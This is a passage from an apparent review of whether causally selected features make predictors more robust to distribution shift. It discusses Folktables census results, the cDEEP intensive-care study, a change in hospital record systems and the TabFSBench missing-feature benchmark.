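| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 | 0.750 → 0.392 | 0.804 → 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 | 0.757 → 0.371 | 0.789 → 0.721 |

The causally guided features had the highest out-of-distribution score under all three shifts, beating the raw features by 0.05 to 0.12. They were slightly less accurate than the raw features in distribution on the first two shifts. GRFG did worse than the raw features under every shift, which shows that automatic feature construction can make a model less robust.

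It is less clear that the causal graph is responsible for the improvement. The Folktables test did not compare the method with a version that uses arbitrary groups instead of causal ones, or with a predictor restricted to direct causes. Malarkkan and colleagues made the first comparison on other datasets. Causal groups improved scores by 5% to 12% over random groups of the same size, while groups based on correlation improved them by 2% to 6%. This suggests that the graph contains useful information, but these comparisons did not involve natural shifts. The Folktables results also cover only three shifts and have no error bars.

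Their stress tests agree better with the theory. On data with a known causal structure, the method's advantage over GRFG fell from 4.3% when they hid one of the target's parents to 1.2% when they hid three. When they changed the target's own mechanism, the advantage remained after small and moderate changes but disappeared after a large one.

### Intensive care

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents cDEEP, a method that predicts six outcomes, including kidney injury, sepsis and death, up to 24 hours ahead. The study used records of about 187,000 patients from two American databases. cDEEP alternates between training a network and updating a graph of which measurements affect each outcome. The finished graph selects 17 to 27 of the 39 input variables for each outcome.

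In the main test, the network learned from patients aged 75 or younger and made predictions for older ones. Cheng and colleagues also trained it on patients admitted before 2014 and tested it on later admissions, and report similar conclusions. The second split is closer to the shift a hospital faces, because equipment, treatments and record-keeping change over time.

They compared two versions of cDEEP with four methods that received every variable: IRM, Group DRO, a related method called VREx and a network with dropout. The version restricted to the selected variables matched or beat these methods in most cases, and the version fine-tuned on all the variables did better still. As in Nastl and Hardt's study, adding the variables outside the causal set improved predictions for the new patients. The gain over the other methods must therefore come at least partly from something other than excluding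 those variables, such as the network's design or training.

Some of the selected variables are also not causes in the usual sense. The method assumes that outcomes never affect the measurements, so any symptom that helps prediction enters the graph as a cause. For kidney injury, it selected creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose the condition because damaged kidneys fail to clear it from the blood. For acute respiratory distress, it selected heart and breathing rates, which rise in response to low oxygen. Early symptoms can predict an outcome very well, but the minimax theorem that Cheng and colleagues cite requires the outcome's true parents, which symptoms are not.

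The study is therefore good evidence that a network can still predict well for older patients with about half of the measurements, but it does not test a known causal graph. Using fewer measurements could save tests and make the predictions easier to explain.

### When the records themselves change

Nastl and Hardt point to another intensive-care example as a more promising case for causal knowledge. In 2019, Nestor and colleagues trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. After the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, models trained on the raw records became much less accurate, but accuracy held up well when experts first grouped the different measurements of the same bodily quantity into one feature.

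This resembles a graph in which a patient's condition causes the recorded values and the new system changes only the recording mechanism. To use this, the experts only had to know which recorded items measure the same thing, not the full graph.

Sometimes a feature is missing at test time, which is a risk for any predictor that depends on many inputs. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed features at test time and filled the gaps with average or most common values from the training data. Models lost more accuracy when the missing features were more strongly correlated with the target. With a fifth of the features missing, accuracy on tasks with two labels fell by an average of 7.6% for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, and 2.4% for an ordinary neural network. It fell by 4.8% for the 2023 version of TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on simulated tables, so this kind of pretraining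 did not remove the dependence on missing inputs. Restricting a predictor to causes would help only if the causes were more likely than other features to remain available.
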